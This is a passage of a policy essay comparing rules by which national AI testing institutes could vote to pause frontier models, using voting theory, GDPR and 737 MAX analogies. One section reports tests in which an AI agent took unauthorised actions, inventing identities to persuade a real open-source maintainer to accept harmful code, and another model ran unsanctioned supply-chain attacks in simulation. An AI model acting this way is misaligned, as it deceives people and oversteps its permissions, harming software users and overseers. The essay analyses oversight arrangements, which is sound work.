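Under a majority rule, one institute's mistake is not enough to stop a model. In the earlier calculation with three institutes, majority voting cut the false-alarm rate from 27% under the strictest-finding rule to about 3%. The majority rule is also politically attractive because no government can impose or prevent a pause just by pressuring its own institute.

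Both advantages require that several institutes have tested the model, and that they tested it about equally well. The institutes that would be the obvious voters today meet neither condition.

### Who would vote

The voters would most likely be the members of the network that ran the joint tests, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China and India are not members, although *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) counts India among the countries with an institute.

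The members did not set up the network to vote on models. Its first guidance document, completed in 2026, covers methods such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs. Shortly before the network launched, Adan, Guest and Araujo noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that it had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They proposed that associates and observers could contribute, but that only "core members", countries with an established institute or an equivalent body, should vote.

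All ten current members could probably claim core status, but their testing records differ widely. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the reports on the three published joint exercises to list what each institute did.

| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises it helped lead | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, UK | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
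| US, Japan | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France, South Korea, EU | 2 each | 0 | 1 each |
| Canada, Kenya | 2 each | 0 | 0 |

These figures measure participation in joint tests, not ability. The American institute has completed dozens of evaluations of its own, and the reports don't show whether Canada and Kenya lacked the means to run models or took on other work. Still, UK AISI reports that only the British, Australian and EU teams ran the models in the cyber part of the third exercise. If a pause needed six votes out of ten, then even if those three agreed, at least three other institutes would have had to report adverse findings based on tests they had not run.

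Drafters could instead recognise institutes separately for each threshold, and require each voter to have run its own tests for that kind of danger. This would have a drawback too, because it could exclude institutes with useful expertise. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, which Singapore ran. The automated graders disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so an institute with Kiswahili speakers might catch errors that a better-funded one would miss. Institutes without a vote should therefore still be able to submit tasks and challenge the scoring.

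### Quorum, abstention and missing access

The majority rule as defined at the start counts every recognised institute, including those that never tested the model. Suppose five of ten recognised institutes get access, and four of those five report adverse findings. Four of ten is not a majority, so the model is not paused, even though the probability that it has crossed the threshold is about 99% with the error rates from the earlier calculation.

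Requiring a majority of all ten institutes gives whoever controls access to a model a veto. According to reports cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and UK AISI regained access after 17 days. If only the American institute could test a model, the ten could not reach a majority, whatever that institute found.

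Counting only the institutes that report a finding solves this problem, but if only one institute has tested the model, its adverse finding alone is a majority. A quorum, meaning a minimum number of findings, prevents that, but it lets institutes block a pause by withholding their findings. With a quorum of three, two adverse findings outvote one clearing finding and produce a pause. If the institute that would clear the model withholds its finding, the quorum is not met and there is no pause.

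A safer rule requires at least two adverse findings, and more adverse findings than clearing ones. Abstaining then never helps an institute that wants the model cleared. The rule still fails when only one institute has access, so it should come with a guarantee that a second institute can test the model.

The voting form also needs more than two boxes, including one for institutes that had no access to the model and another for those that tested it and could not rule out a crossing. Only the second answer gives the other institutes information about the model, and an institute that chooses it should have to publish what further tests would settle the question. Neither answer should count as a finding that the model has not crossed the threshold.

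### Simple majority or more

Governments often require more than a simple majority for serious decisions. The European Data Protection Board, for example, initially needs two-thirds of its members to settle a cross-border dispute. For a decision to pause, requiring more than a simple majority mostly adds misses. Suppose ten institutes all test the model, with independent errors at the rates given earlier. Requiring six adverse findings, a simple majority, would miss 15% of the models that had crossed the threshold, and requiring seven, a two-thirds majority, would miss 35%. The stricter rule would prevent almost no false alarms, because six or more institutes would wrongly flag only about one in 7,000 models that had not crossed.

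*Are qualified majority rules special?* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) found, much as Sah and Stiglitz did, that no single size of majority is always best. The best size depends on how large the group is, how able its members are and how strongly it favours the status quo beforehand.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

Equal votes are a poor way to combine unequal institutes. Nitzan and Paroush had earlier worked out the best weights in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). An institute that is right with probability *p* should have the weight

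$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The group then chooses the side with the larger total weight. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) sets out the conditions for this rule: the voters err independently, the two answers are equally likely beforehand, and each voter's accuracy is known. The rule also treats the two kinds of error as equally bad.

If three institutes have accuracies of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.7, their weights are about 2.94, 0.85 and 0.85. The two weaker institutes have a combined weight of 1.69, so the first should outvote them. The first institute is right 95% of the time, whereas a simple majority of the three would be right only 89% of the time. Four institutes with an accuracy of 0.7 would be needed to outvote it.

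Less accurate institutes can still be useful as tie-breakers. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider two voters who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than relying on one of the better voters alone. If the two better voters decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't, the group is right 92.7% of the time.

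For pauses, the formula needs two corrections. The first is for rare crossings and costly misses. If a share π of models has crossed and a miss is *C* times as bad as a false alarm, a pause is worthwhile when the adverse weight exceeds the clearing weight by more than

$$\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi C}$$

Suppose only the first institute in the three-institute example reports an adverse finding. Its lead is 1.25. If one model in ten has crossed the threshold, the chance that this one has is 28%, and a pause is worthwhile if *C* is above about 2.6.

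The second correction matters more. If one model in ten has crossed the threshold, an institute that clears every model without testing it is right 90% of the time, so the formula would give it a weight of 2.20, more than the two weaker institutes combined. Weights should instead depend on the detection rate *D* and the false-alarm rate *F*. An adverse finding gets a weight of ln(*D*/*F*), and a clearing one gets ln((1 − *F*)/(1 − *D*)). The institute that clears everything then gets a weight of zero. With the earlier rates of 70% for *D* and 10% for *F*, an adverse finding gets 1.95 and a clearing one gets 1.10, which are the logarithms of the factors 7 and 3 in the earlier odds calculation.

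Nobody knows these rates for any institute. Berend and Kontorovich show that when accuracies have to be estimated from track records, no rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies. An institute with a short record of five trial models, all judged correctly, would have an estimated accuracy of 1 and therefore an infinite weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a cruder weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. In the example, this gives weights of 0.45, 0.2 and 0.2, so the first institute still outvotes the other two, but three institutes with an accuracy of 0.7 would now outvote it.

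Governments would probably resist published scores even if someone could measure them. A low score would officially label a country's institute as bad at its job, and its government would have to explain to voters why it had accepted a smaller say. Attackers and developers could also learn from the score which dangers that institute tends to overlook. Since the score would determine voting power, governments would fight over which models were used to set it. Scores also go out of date when institutes change. Wählisch points out that the Trump administration renamed the American institute in 2025 and shifted its mission toward national security and competitiveness. A score from before such a change may be a poor guide to the institute's work afterward.

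Shapley and Grofman mention that experts can rate one another when there is no track record. Among governments, that would invite trading of favours. It seems more workable to weight the finding rather than the country. A finding would count for more if the institute ran the model itself, had a version without safeguards and used a large enough computing budget. Drafters don't need exact numbers. In the three-institute example, the first institute should prevail whenever its accuracy is above about 84%, so two or three grades of finding may be enough.

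All of these weights assume that voters want the same thing and differ only in skill. NIST (2026) says that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. This is normal for a national agency, but weighting votes by accuracy does not correct for it.

### Adding members to change the result

If every recognised institute counts in the total, governments can cancel a pause by recognising more institutes. Six adverse findings out of ten are a majority, but if two more institutes join and never test the model, six out of twelve is a tie, which means no pause. If only reported findings count, new institutes that report nothing make no difference, but a government could still sponsor new institutes that it expected to vote its way.

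*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany decided in June 2026 to create an institute, and that joint statements with Britain and France indicate it will join the network. The decision implements a commitment from 2024, and nothing suggests that Germany is creating the institute to gain a vote. But the EU and France are already members, so Germany's entry would give the EU bloc three of eleven votes. If every other EU country also joined and the other eight members stayed the same, 28 of the 36 votes would come from inside the EU.

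Germany's institute is also to have a purely non-regulatory mandate, and interest groups want it kept separate from regulators so that developers will trust it. Giving it a vote that could stop a model's release would strain that arrangement. The German government might have to cast the vote itself, using the institute's finding as advice.

Adan, Guest and Araujo argue that new members bring money, staff and legitimacy, though some may have less expertise or weaker cybersecurity. They also suggest that regional institutes could represent many countries, which would avoid duplicated work and, under a voting rule, would limit a region to one vote. Shapley and Grofman similarly group voters who tend to err together into a bloc, find the best rule for decisions inside the bloc, and then weight it as a single voter. But the relevant blocs may not be regional, because two institutes on different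 continents that use the same tests could share more errors than two neighbours that use different ones.

The simplest protection would be for governments to close the list of voters before a developer submits a model. A new institute could then vote only on models submitted after it has passed an entry test. Governments should apply the same rule to removals, since expelling an institute also changes the number of voters.

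### Pooling the evidence before the vote

Even perfectly weighted votes lose information, because a yes or a no does not show how strong the evidence was. Suppose A, with a large budget, obtains a result that is 50 times as likely if the model has crossed the threshold as if it has not. B and C, with small budgets, each find nothing, a result that is only twice as likely if the model has not crossed as if it has. The vote is two to one for clearing the model. But if the probability that the model had crossed was 10% before the tests, the combined evidence raises it to 58%.

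A vote can also miss a crossing that is visible only in the institutes' combined results. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires attacks on "many" well-defended systems. If the model breaks a browser in A's tests, an operating system in B's and a cloud server in C's, each institute may reasonably report that one system is not many. All three then clear the model, and even the strictest-finding rule produces no pause, although their combined results show successful attacks on three kinds of system.

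The network has some practice at pooling results. In the cyber part of the third exercise, five institutes analysed the transcripts, and the participants used a shared statistical model that accounts for clustering and uncertainty in the results. But they were studying methods on existing models. Pooling is much harder before a release, when a pause would do most good. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should not share pre-release results with the whole network by default, because leaks could help rivals and damage developers' trust in the institutes. She allows that they might share these results with particular allies.

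That would leave some voters unable to see the evidence. Drafters could restrict the vote to institutes cleared to read the logs, or let the others vote on a summary they cannot check. The first option seems better, although it makes the group of voters smaller and less representative.

If three institutes are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. If two of them defer to whichever institute reports first, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and their agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is. Deference helps when the first institute is much more accurate than the others. If the three are right 95%, 70% and 70% of the time, following the first raises the group's accuracy from 89% to 95%. But the others may follow the most senior or best-funded institute instead of the most accurate one.

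Shared methods, like the shared software discussed earlier, have a similar effect over a longer period. Thurnherr warns that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture" and argues that several institutes should examine some results separately.

As in joint testing, each institute should first work separately and submit a sealed finding with its scores and an estimate of how strong its evidence is. The institutes would then exchange logs, rerun disputed tests and vote. An institute that changed its finding would have to name the log entry or rerun that led to the change, since another institute's conclusion is not new evidence about the model. A new majority would deserve more trust than the old one if two institutes switched after learning that institute A's success came from a leaked answer, but less if they switched because A is American or British.

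## Letting the developer's home country decide

A vote among institutes works only if several of them can test the model, and the government of the developer's home country is usually best placed to arrange or prevent that. The home-country rule therefore leaves the decision to that country's institute.

In the calculation with three equally good institutes, this rule made both kinds of error more often than a majority vote. It can be justified only by factors the calculation left out, or by the home institute being much better than the others.

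### Power, access and a single answer

A finding achieves little if nobody can act on it. The American government can reach the staff, servers and model weights of Anthropic and OpenAI, as it showed when it halted two Anthropic models in June 2026. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as evidence of licensing without a law behind it. The complaint may well be right, but the episode also shows that a home government can hold back a model with just a request, whereas a British request to OpenAI would have depended on the company's goodwill.

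Under the other three rules, the home government might have to enforce a finding that its own institute rejects. A treaty would have to bind it to do so, and it might break the treaty when the stakes were high. Under the home-country rule, it only has to enforce its own institute's findings, so governments would probably find this rule the easiest of the four to agree to and keep.

Greater access is a weaker reason to let the developer's home country decide than it seems. A home institute may see the weights, versions of the model without safeguards, and classified information about threats. That information could improve its judgement, since an agency that knows how critical systems are defended can better assess whether a model could break into them. But a developer can give foreign testers most of the unclassified material. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK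 Pre-Release Testing*, recalls that Anthropic described such cooperation in September 2025. Anthropic said it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations, and internal security information, and that their results led it to change its defences. Only the classified information is hard to share, and close allies share some of it.

The rule also gives a developer one answer from one institute, so nobody has to settle who may vote, what counts as a quorum or whether a finding is credible. This saves time and testing costs, and the savings matter most when the institutes would have agreed anyway.

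### Costs that fall on other countries

A model released in one country can help attackers anywhere, while the income from it goes largely to the developer's home country. A home government that weighs only its own citizens' interests will therefore accept more risk than the world should, even if it is honest about the evidence.

Suppose that, counting everyone, a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The home country suffers 30% of the harm from a miss but bears 80% of the cost of a mistaken pause. These shares are invented. If *P* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, a pause is worthwhile for the world when

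$$10P > 1 - P$$

and for the home country when

$$0.3 \times 10P > 0.8\,(1 - P)$$

The world is better off with a pause when *P* is above 9%, but the home government prefers a pause only when *P* is above 21%. Between those figures, it would release a model that the world would be better off pausing. Foreign governments have the opposite bias. A foreign government that suffers 5% of the harm from a miss and bears 1% of the cost of a pause would want to pause whenever *P* is above 2%, which is a reason not to let a single foreign government decide either.

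An institute can settle borderline cases the way its government would like without misreporting any results, because thresholds contain words like "many" and "significantly". In principle, the costs of acting on a finding should not affect the finding itself, because the institute reports only what the model can do and the government decides what to do about it.

Home governments can also be too hard on a company. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the Trump administration, concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. But it points to the administration's separate legal fight with Anthropic, and warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. That scenario is hypothetical, but it would be hard to rule out if one government made the final decision and didn't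 have to publish its reasons.

### Errors that nobody can overrule

If the home institute fails to elicit an ability, the home-country rule provides no way to correct the mistake, because the home institute can ignore better results published by other institutes.

AISI's recent tests show what a foreign institute can add. According to Ticong, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs in cyber tests reported in summer 2026, and 17 of these actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one run, an agent made up identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and the model's behaviour, paused some external cyber tests and tightened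 its containment.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, this time in fully simulated environments. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Both this result and the earlier one concern what a model tends to do, not whether its abilities cross a threshold, so neither is an adverse finding. But both came from a foreign institute testing American models, and at least the first led a developer to change its practice.

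Published documents are a poor substitute for such tests. The Norwegian research organisation Simula examined what Anthropic had published about its June models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because those results depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks. A government whose institute had no access to the model would have to accept those results without checking them.

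### Which country is home

The rule needs a definition of "home", and the obvious definitions can lead to different countries. Anthropic is an American company, but its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 names Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider of its general-purpose models in the European Economic Area. Defining home by the legal provider in each market could make Ireland the home country for Europe, while defining it by where the weights are or where the company trained the model could make it a third country. Drafters should settle the definition before a dispute and choose one that a company cannot satisfy by moving its registered office.

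Chinese models make the rule harder to accept. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are Chinese, so the American and British findings on them would be only advisory. China is not a member of the network whose institutes would most likely be recognised, so there might be no recognised institute to make the decision. If China joined, its institute would have the final say on models whose weights anyone can download. To have the final say on OpenAI's models, the American government would have to give China the final say on Moonshot's. It probably would not agree to that, and a rule limited to friendly countries would not cover some of the disputes that most need a rule.

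### Mythos 5.1 and the American request

The events of September and October 2026 show how a home government can use its influence over access. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as the generally available Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, to a limited set of American organisations. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before the release. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

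The limited release alone does not explain the decision. Ticong points out that AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations after a government review. British access had not ended altogether, since AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra about a week before the news broke.

A second opinion on Mythos 5.1 would have been useful. In its system card, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model is below the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It also describes the model's cyber abilities as the strongest of any model it had released. In one test, the model turned crashes in the Firefox browser's code into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. Outside testers, including METR, examined parts of the model's behaviour, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

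On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted this "because they're American companies" and applied the same policy to all new frontier models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The new models included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly. The companies had launched all three on 22 September, so AISI could presumably still have tested the public versions, with their safeguards on.

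Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House's stated aim was to make American systems secure before partners received the models. The aim is reasonable because a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software gives whoever has it first a head start on repairing them, and every additional copy or user account increases the chance of a leak. But British hospitals and power stations run much of the same software, and the policy gave their defenders no such head start.

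Anthropic's reason for holding back Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier is less clear. In its announcement, the company said it was working with the American government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to be going along with the White House so far. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says a White House order prompted the restriction, but the other accounts describe a request, and Anthropic has not publicly confirmed the link.

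The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. Butcher's summary of that report says AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. By then, 40 days had passed since the release of Mythos 5.1. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) says the change allowed American developers to share models with Britain without running afoul of the administration, but did not oblige them to. Narayan said the next day that he was very confident of Britain's access to the latest models. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that, when asked whether the access would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

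AISI seems to have kept its access since then. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and the contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the model's system card, includes a section on testing by AISI. On 1 December, AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026), for which it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, with cyber safeguards disabled. Both models found their own way into a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a weakness. AISI does not say in the report whether it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before or after the public release. It is also unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

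### Testing first and deciding first

The White House asked for priority in testing, but it did not claim that an American finding would override a British one, and no British finding on these models was in dispute. The episode is therefore not an example of the home-country rule, although it shows how a government could get much the same result without it.

Suppose institute A, in the developer's home country, tests first and clears the model, and the developer releases it before B and C get access. The only finding clears the model, so none of the four rules produces a pause. The rules have no effect until B and C finish their tests, and by then users have the model. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can take it back.

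If A tests the model first and its finding is adverse, the home-country and strictest-finding rules pause the model, but the majority rule does not, because B and C count as silent. Under the single-credible-finding rule, A's finding may fail a quality test that requires an independent rerun, since no other institute has the model.

Letting the home institute test first does much less harm if the other institutes can still test the model before its release. An agreement could give the home institute a fixed head start, say two weeks, and then guarantee the others a minimum period with the same version of the model. The home government could then repair its own systems first without making the other institutes' findings too late. Under the American framework's 30-day window, whether foreign institutes could also test the model before its public release would matter more than the number of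 days.

### Data protection: a lead authority that others can overrule

The European Union has used a modified home-country rule since 2018. Under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the data protection regulator of the country where it has its main European establishment, known as its lead authority. For many American technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

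Under Article 60, the lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If none objects, the draft binds them all. An objection must be "relevant and reasoned", which includes showing that the draft poses significant risks to people's rights. The lead authority can accept the objection and revise the draft, or refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, on which the national regulators sit.

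Article 65 then gives the board one month to reach a binding decision by a two-thirds majority, with a second month for complex cases. If it fails, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority, and the chair breaks a tie. The lead authority still issues the final decision but has to follow the board's.

The WhatsApp case shows how much the result can change. The Irish regulator began investigating in December 2018 whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Two years later it circulated a draft with a proposed fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight authorities objected, and the regulator could not reach agreement with them. In July 2021 the board told it to find further breaches and reassess the fine. The final fine, announced in September, was €225 million, 4.5 to 7.5 times the original proposal. WhatsApp also got three months to comply with the law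 instead of six.

The authorities were looking at the same practices and disagreed more about judgement than measurement. The Irish regulator had concluded that the scrambled phone numbers of people who did not use WhatsApp were not personal data, but the board concluded that they were. They also disagreed about how to count several breaches at once and how the parent company's turnover should affect the fine. In a later case about Facebook's data transfers to the United States, the Irish draft proposed no fine, but after the board intervened, the fine was €1.2 billion.

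Critics have long accused Ireland of being lenient towards companies that bring it jobs and tax revenue. Both reversals are consistent with that accusation but don't prove it, since the Irish regulator gave legal reasons for its position and a regulator can be cautious about fines without being partial. The motive matters little to a drafter, because a rule that lets others overturn the home authority's judgement works the same way whether the authority was biased or mistaken.

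A version for AI could let the home institute's finding stand unless two-thirds of the recognised institutes report the opposite. Suppose ten institutes test each model, their errors are independent, and each has the same rates as before, 70% for detection and 10% for false alarms.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Misses per 1,000 models | False alarms per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
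| Home institute alone | 70% | 10% | 30 | 90 |
| Home institute, unless seven of ten disagree | 84% | 0.5% | 16 | 5 |

Letting the other institutes overrule the home institute's finding removes nearly half of the misses and almost all of the false alarms. With only three institutes, letting the other two overturn the home finding when they agree is the same as majority rule.

These gains depend on the other institutes running their own tests. In the WhatsApp case, the objecting authorities worked largely from the Irish file. If the home institute had failed to elicit an ability, nine institutes reading its logs would probably miss it too. They could correct only its interpretation of the results. The board can now partly overcome the limits of the file, because the EU's General Court confirmed in January 2025 that the board may order a lead authority to investigate further. The equivalent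 for AI would be the power to demand another test.

The data protection system is also slow. The WhatsApp case took more than two and a half years, including about eight months from draft to announcement. A frontier model may have had several successors by then. In an emergency, Article 66 lets any authority concerned take provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, used this power in July 2023 to ban Meta from behavioural advertising without users' consent. In October the board extended the ban to the European Economic Area.

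Two differences limit the comparison. The national authorities apply one law, and courts can make them follow the board, while no court could make an American agency follow a board of AI institutes. A fine can also be changed later, and raising it makes up for some of the earlier leniency, but nothing similar is possible for a dangerous model whose weights are already public.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

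Aviation relies more heavily on the home country. The regulator in the country where an aircraft is designed certifies it, and other regulators often accept most of that work, although each can check it and close its airspace to the aircraft. For Boeing, the home regulator is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An automated system had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia after the same system activated, killing 157 people.

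China grounded its MAX aircraft on 11 March, and Indonesia followed the same day. The FAA told other regulators that the aircraft was airworthy. Singapore, Australia, the UK and the EU's aviation agency all suspended flights on 12 March, while the FAA said it still had no basis for a grounding. Canada acted on 13 March, citing new satellite data on the flight paths of the two aircraft that had crashed. The United States grounded the MAX later that day, citing similar data as well as evidence from the crash site.

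| Regulator | Stopped flights | Approved the return | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 | New software, revised procedures and pilot training |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 | Added a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 | Added the same option, and barred the autopilot from some high-precision approaches |
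| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 | Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023 |

Of these four, the home regulator, the FAA, was the last to ground the aircraft and the first to let it return. The FAA had a defensible reason for waiting in March, so this sequence does not prove bias. It wanted evidence that the crashes had a common cause, while the regulators that acted earlier relied mainly on the similarity between the crashes. If the similarity had been a coincidence, the first groundings would have been false alarms.

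The second MAX crash followed four months in which no major regulator grounded the aircraft and most relied on the FAA's assessment. No MAX crashed during the two days of disagreement between the Chinese and American grounding orders. Letting the strictest finding prevail would not have prevented the second crash, because no regulator had made an adverse finding. Deference to the FAA had left the others with little independent knowledge of the system that failed. Applied to AI, this suggests that giving the home institute the last word does some of its harm before any findings conflict, since other governments have less reason to pay for tests that cannot change the outcome.

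The return to service is better evidence for the value of independent review. The European agency reviewed the design itself and ran its own test flights before it approved the aircraft. It kept most of the American solution and added to it. Boeing had good reason to cooperate because it could not sell aircraft to European airlines without the agency's approval. A government that can close a large market could press an AI developer for access to its models in the same way. Britain has a testing institute but so far lacks that power, which the EU has.

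If the strictest-finding rule had governed the end of the pause, every country would have had to wait for China, which approved the return more than a year after the FAA did, at a time when trade relations between China and the United States were poor. Aviation regulators could avoid this because each decided for itself.

Governments cannot rely on the same freedom with AI models. When Singapore closed its airspace to the MAX, it protected everyone in Singapore from a crash. If Singapore blocked an AI model, an attacker in another country could still use it against Singapore's banks. A crash is also public and quickly prompts an investigation, whereas a model's part in a cyberattack may never be discovered. Foreign regulators could see that something was wrong with the MAX before Boeing or the FAA gave them any information. An institute without access to a model may have no such warning.

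## When governments report findings strategically

The error rates used so far assume that every institute reports what it finds, but its government may prefer a particular finding. An adverse finding delays a foreign company's model while domestic rivals catch up, and a clearing finding lets a domestic company start selling. An institute can reach the preferred finding without lying. It can interpret a vague threshold in its government's favor or, if it wants to clear the model, test on a small budget and stop early.

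In this section, a pause means a halt to release, so the strictest-finding rule gives each government a veto over every foreign model. A government might not have to use its veto. If the developer's home country believes the threat, the government making it can agree not to report a crossing in exchange for something unrelated to the model's danger, such as looser export controls on chips.

### One biased institute out of three

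Suppose one of the three institutes from the earlier calculation ignores its own tests. The other two still each detect 70% of models that have crossed the threshold and raise false alarms on 10% of those that haven't. Each cell in the table gives the rule's detection rate, then its false-alarm rate.

| Rule | All honest | One always reports a crossing | One always clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest finding | 0.97 / 0.27 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 0.19 |
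| Majority | 0.78 / 0.03 | 0.91 / 0.19 | 0.49 / 0.01 |
| Home country, home institute biased | 0.70 / 0.10 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Home country, foreign institute biased | 0.70 / 0.10 | 0.70 / 0.10 | 0.70 / 0.10 |
| Single credible finding | 0.95 / 0.09 | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.86 / 0.06 |

If one institute always reports a crossing, a majority finds a crossing whenever at least one of the other two also reports one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.3², or 0.91, for a crossed model and 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, for an uncrossed one. If one institute always reports no crossing, both of the others must report one, and the chances fall to 0.7², or 0.49, and 0.1², or 0.01. The last row uses the hypothetical quality test from before and assumes that a made-up finding passes it as often as an honest mistake does, 30% of the time.

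The strictest-finding rule holds up well against a government that protects its own company but offers no defence against one that wants to obstruct a rival. The majority rule is more vulnerable to protection than to obstruction. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an institute that always reports a crossing raises the majority rule's expected loss per model only from 0.24 to 0.26 (in units of one false alarm), whereas one that always clears the model raises it to 0.52. Under the home-country rule only the home institute's finding counts, so a foreign government cannot obstruct a rival's model, but the home government can protect its own company.

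Both biases could easily be present at once. If A, the home institute, always clears the model and B, a rival's institute, always reports a crossing, the strictest-finding rule pauses every model and the home-country rule pauses none. Under the majority rule, A and B cancel out and C decides alone, with its usual rates of 0.70 and 0.10. This is worse than the majority rule would do with three honest institutes, but much better than the other two rules.

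Real bias would probably be less blatant than always reporting a crossing. If B reported a crossing in only half of the cases it would otherwise have cleared, the strictest-finding rule would raise false alarms on 64% of uncrossed models and the majority rule on 11%. The single-credible-finding rule's false-alarm rate depends on how many of B's made-up findings its quality test rejects. If B always reported a crossing, a test that let through 5% of its made-up findings instead of 30% would lower the rate from 34% to 13%.

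### Several institutes under the same pressure

A powerful government could also pressure its allies' institutes to find that a rival's model has crossed the threshold. The majority rule offers no protection if two of the three institutes give in, and their agreement would look like strong evidence.

Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, analyses a court that took this problem seriously. Under Talmudic law the Sanhedrin, which tried capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Dewan's explanation is that a ruler who controls a court can easily get a unanimous conviction, while a single dissent suggests that the judges were free. Let λ be the chance that someone has pressed all three institutes into reporting a crossing whatever they found. With the error rates used here, three adverse findings multiply the odds of a crossing by

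$$\frac{(1-\lambda)\,0.7^3+\lambda}{(1-\lambda)\,0.1^3+\lambda}$$

If two institutes report that a model has crossed the threshold and one reports that it has not, the odds of a crossing rise by a factor of about 16. This factor does not depend on λ, the probability that the institutes were under pressure to report a crossing, because institutes under pressure would not have split. Three adverse findings raise the odds by the same factor when λ is about 2%, and by less when λ is higher. If λ is 10% and one model in ten has crossed, the probability of a crossing is 31% after three adverse findings and 64% after a two-to-one split.

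Governments should not copy the Sanhedrin's rule. Dewan assumes that convicting an innocent person is the graver error, while a government that fears dangerous models would worry more about clearing one. The rule would also be easy to abuse, since A could clear its own company's model by adding a false adverse finding to make the vote unanimous. Unanimity is still a reason for suspicion when allied institutes all find against a rival's model, and the others should check the logs before counting those votes.

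### Honest institutes that vote strategically

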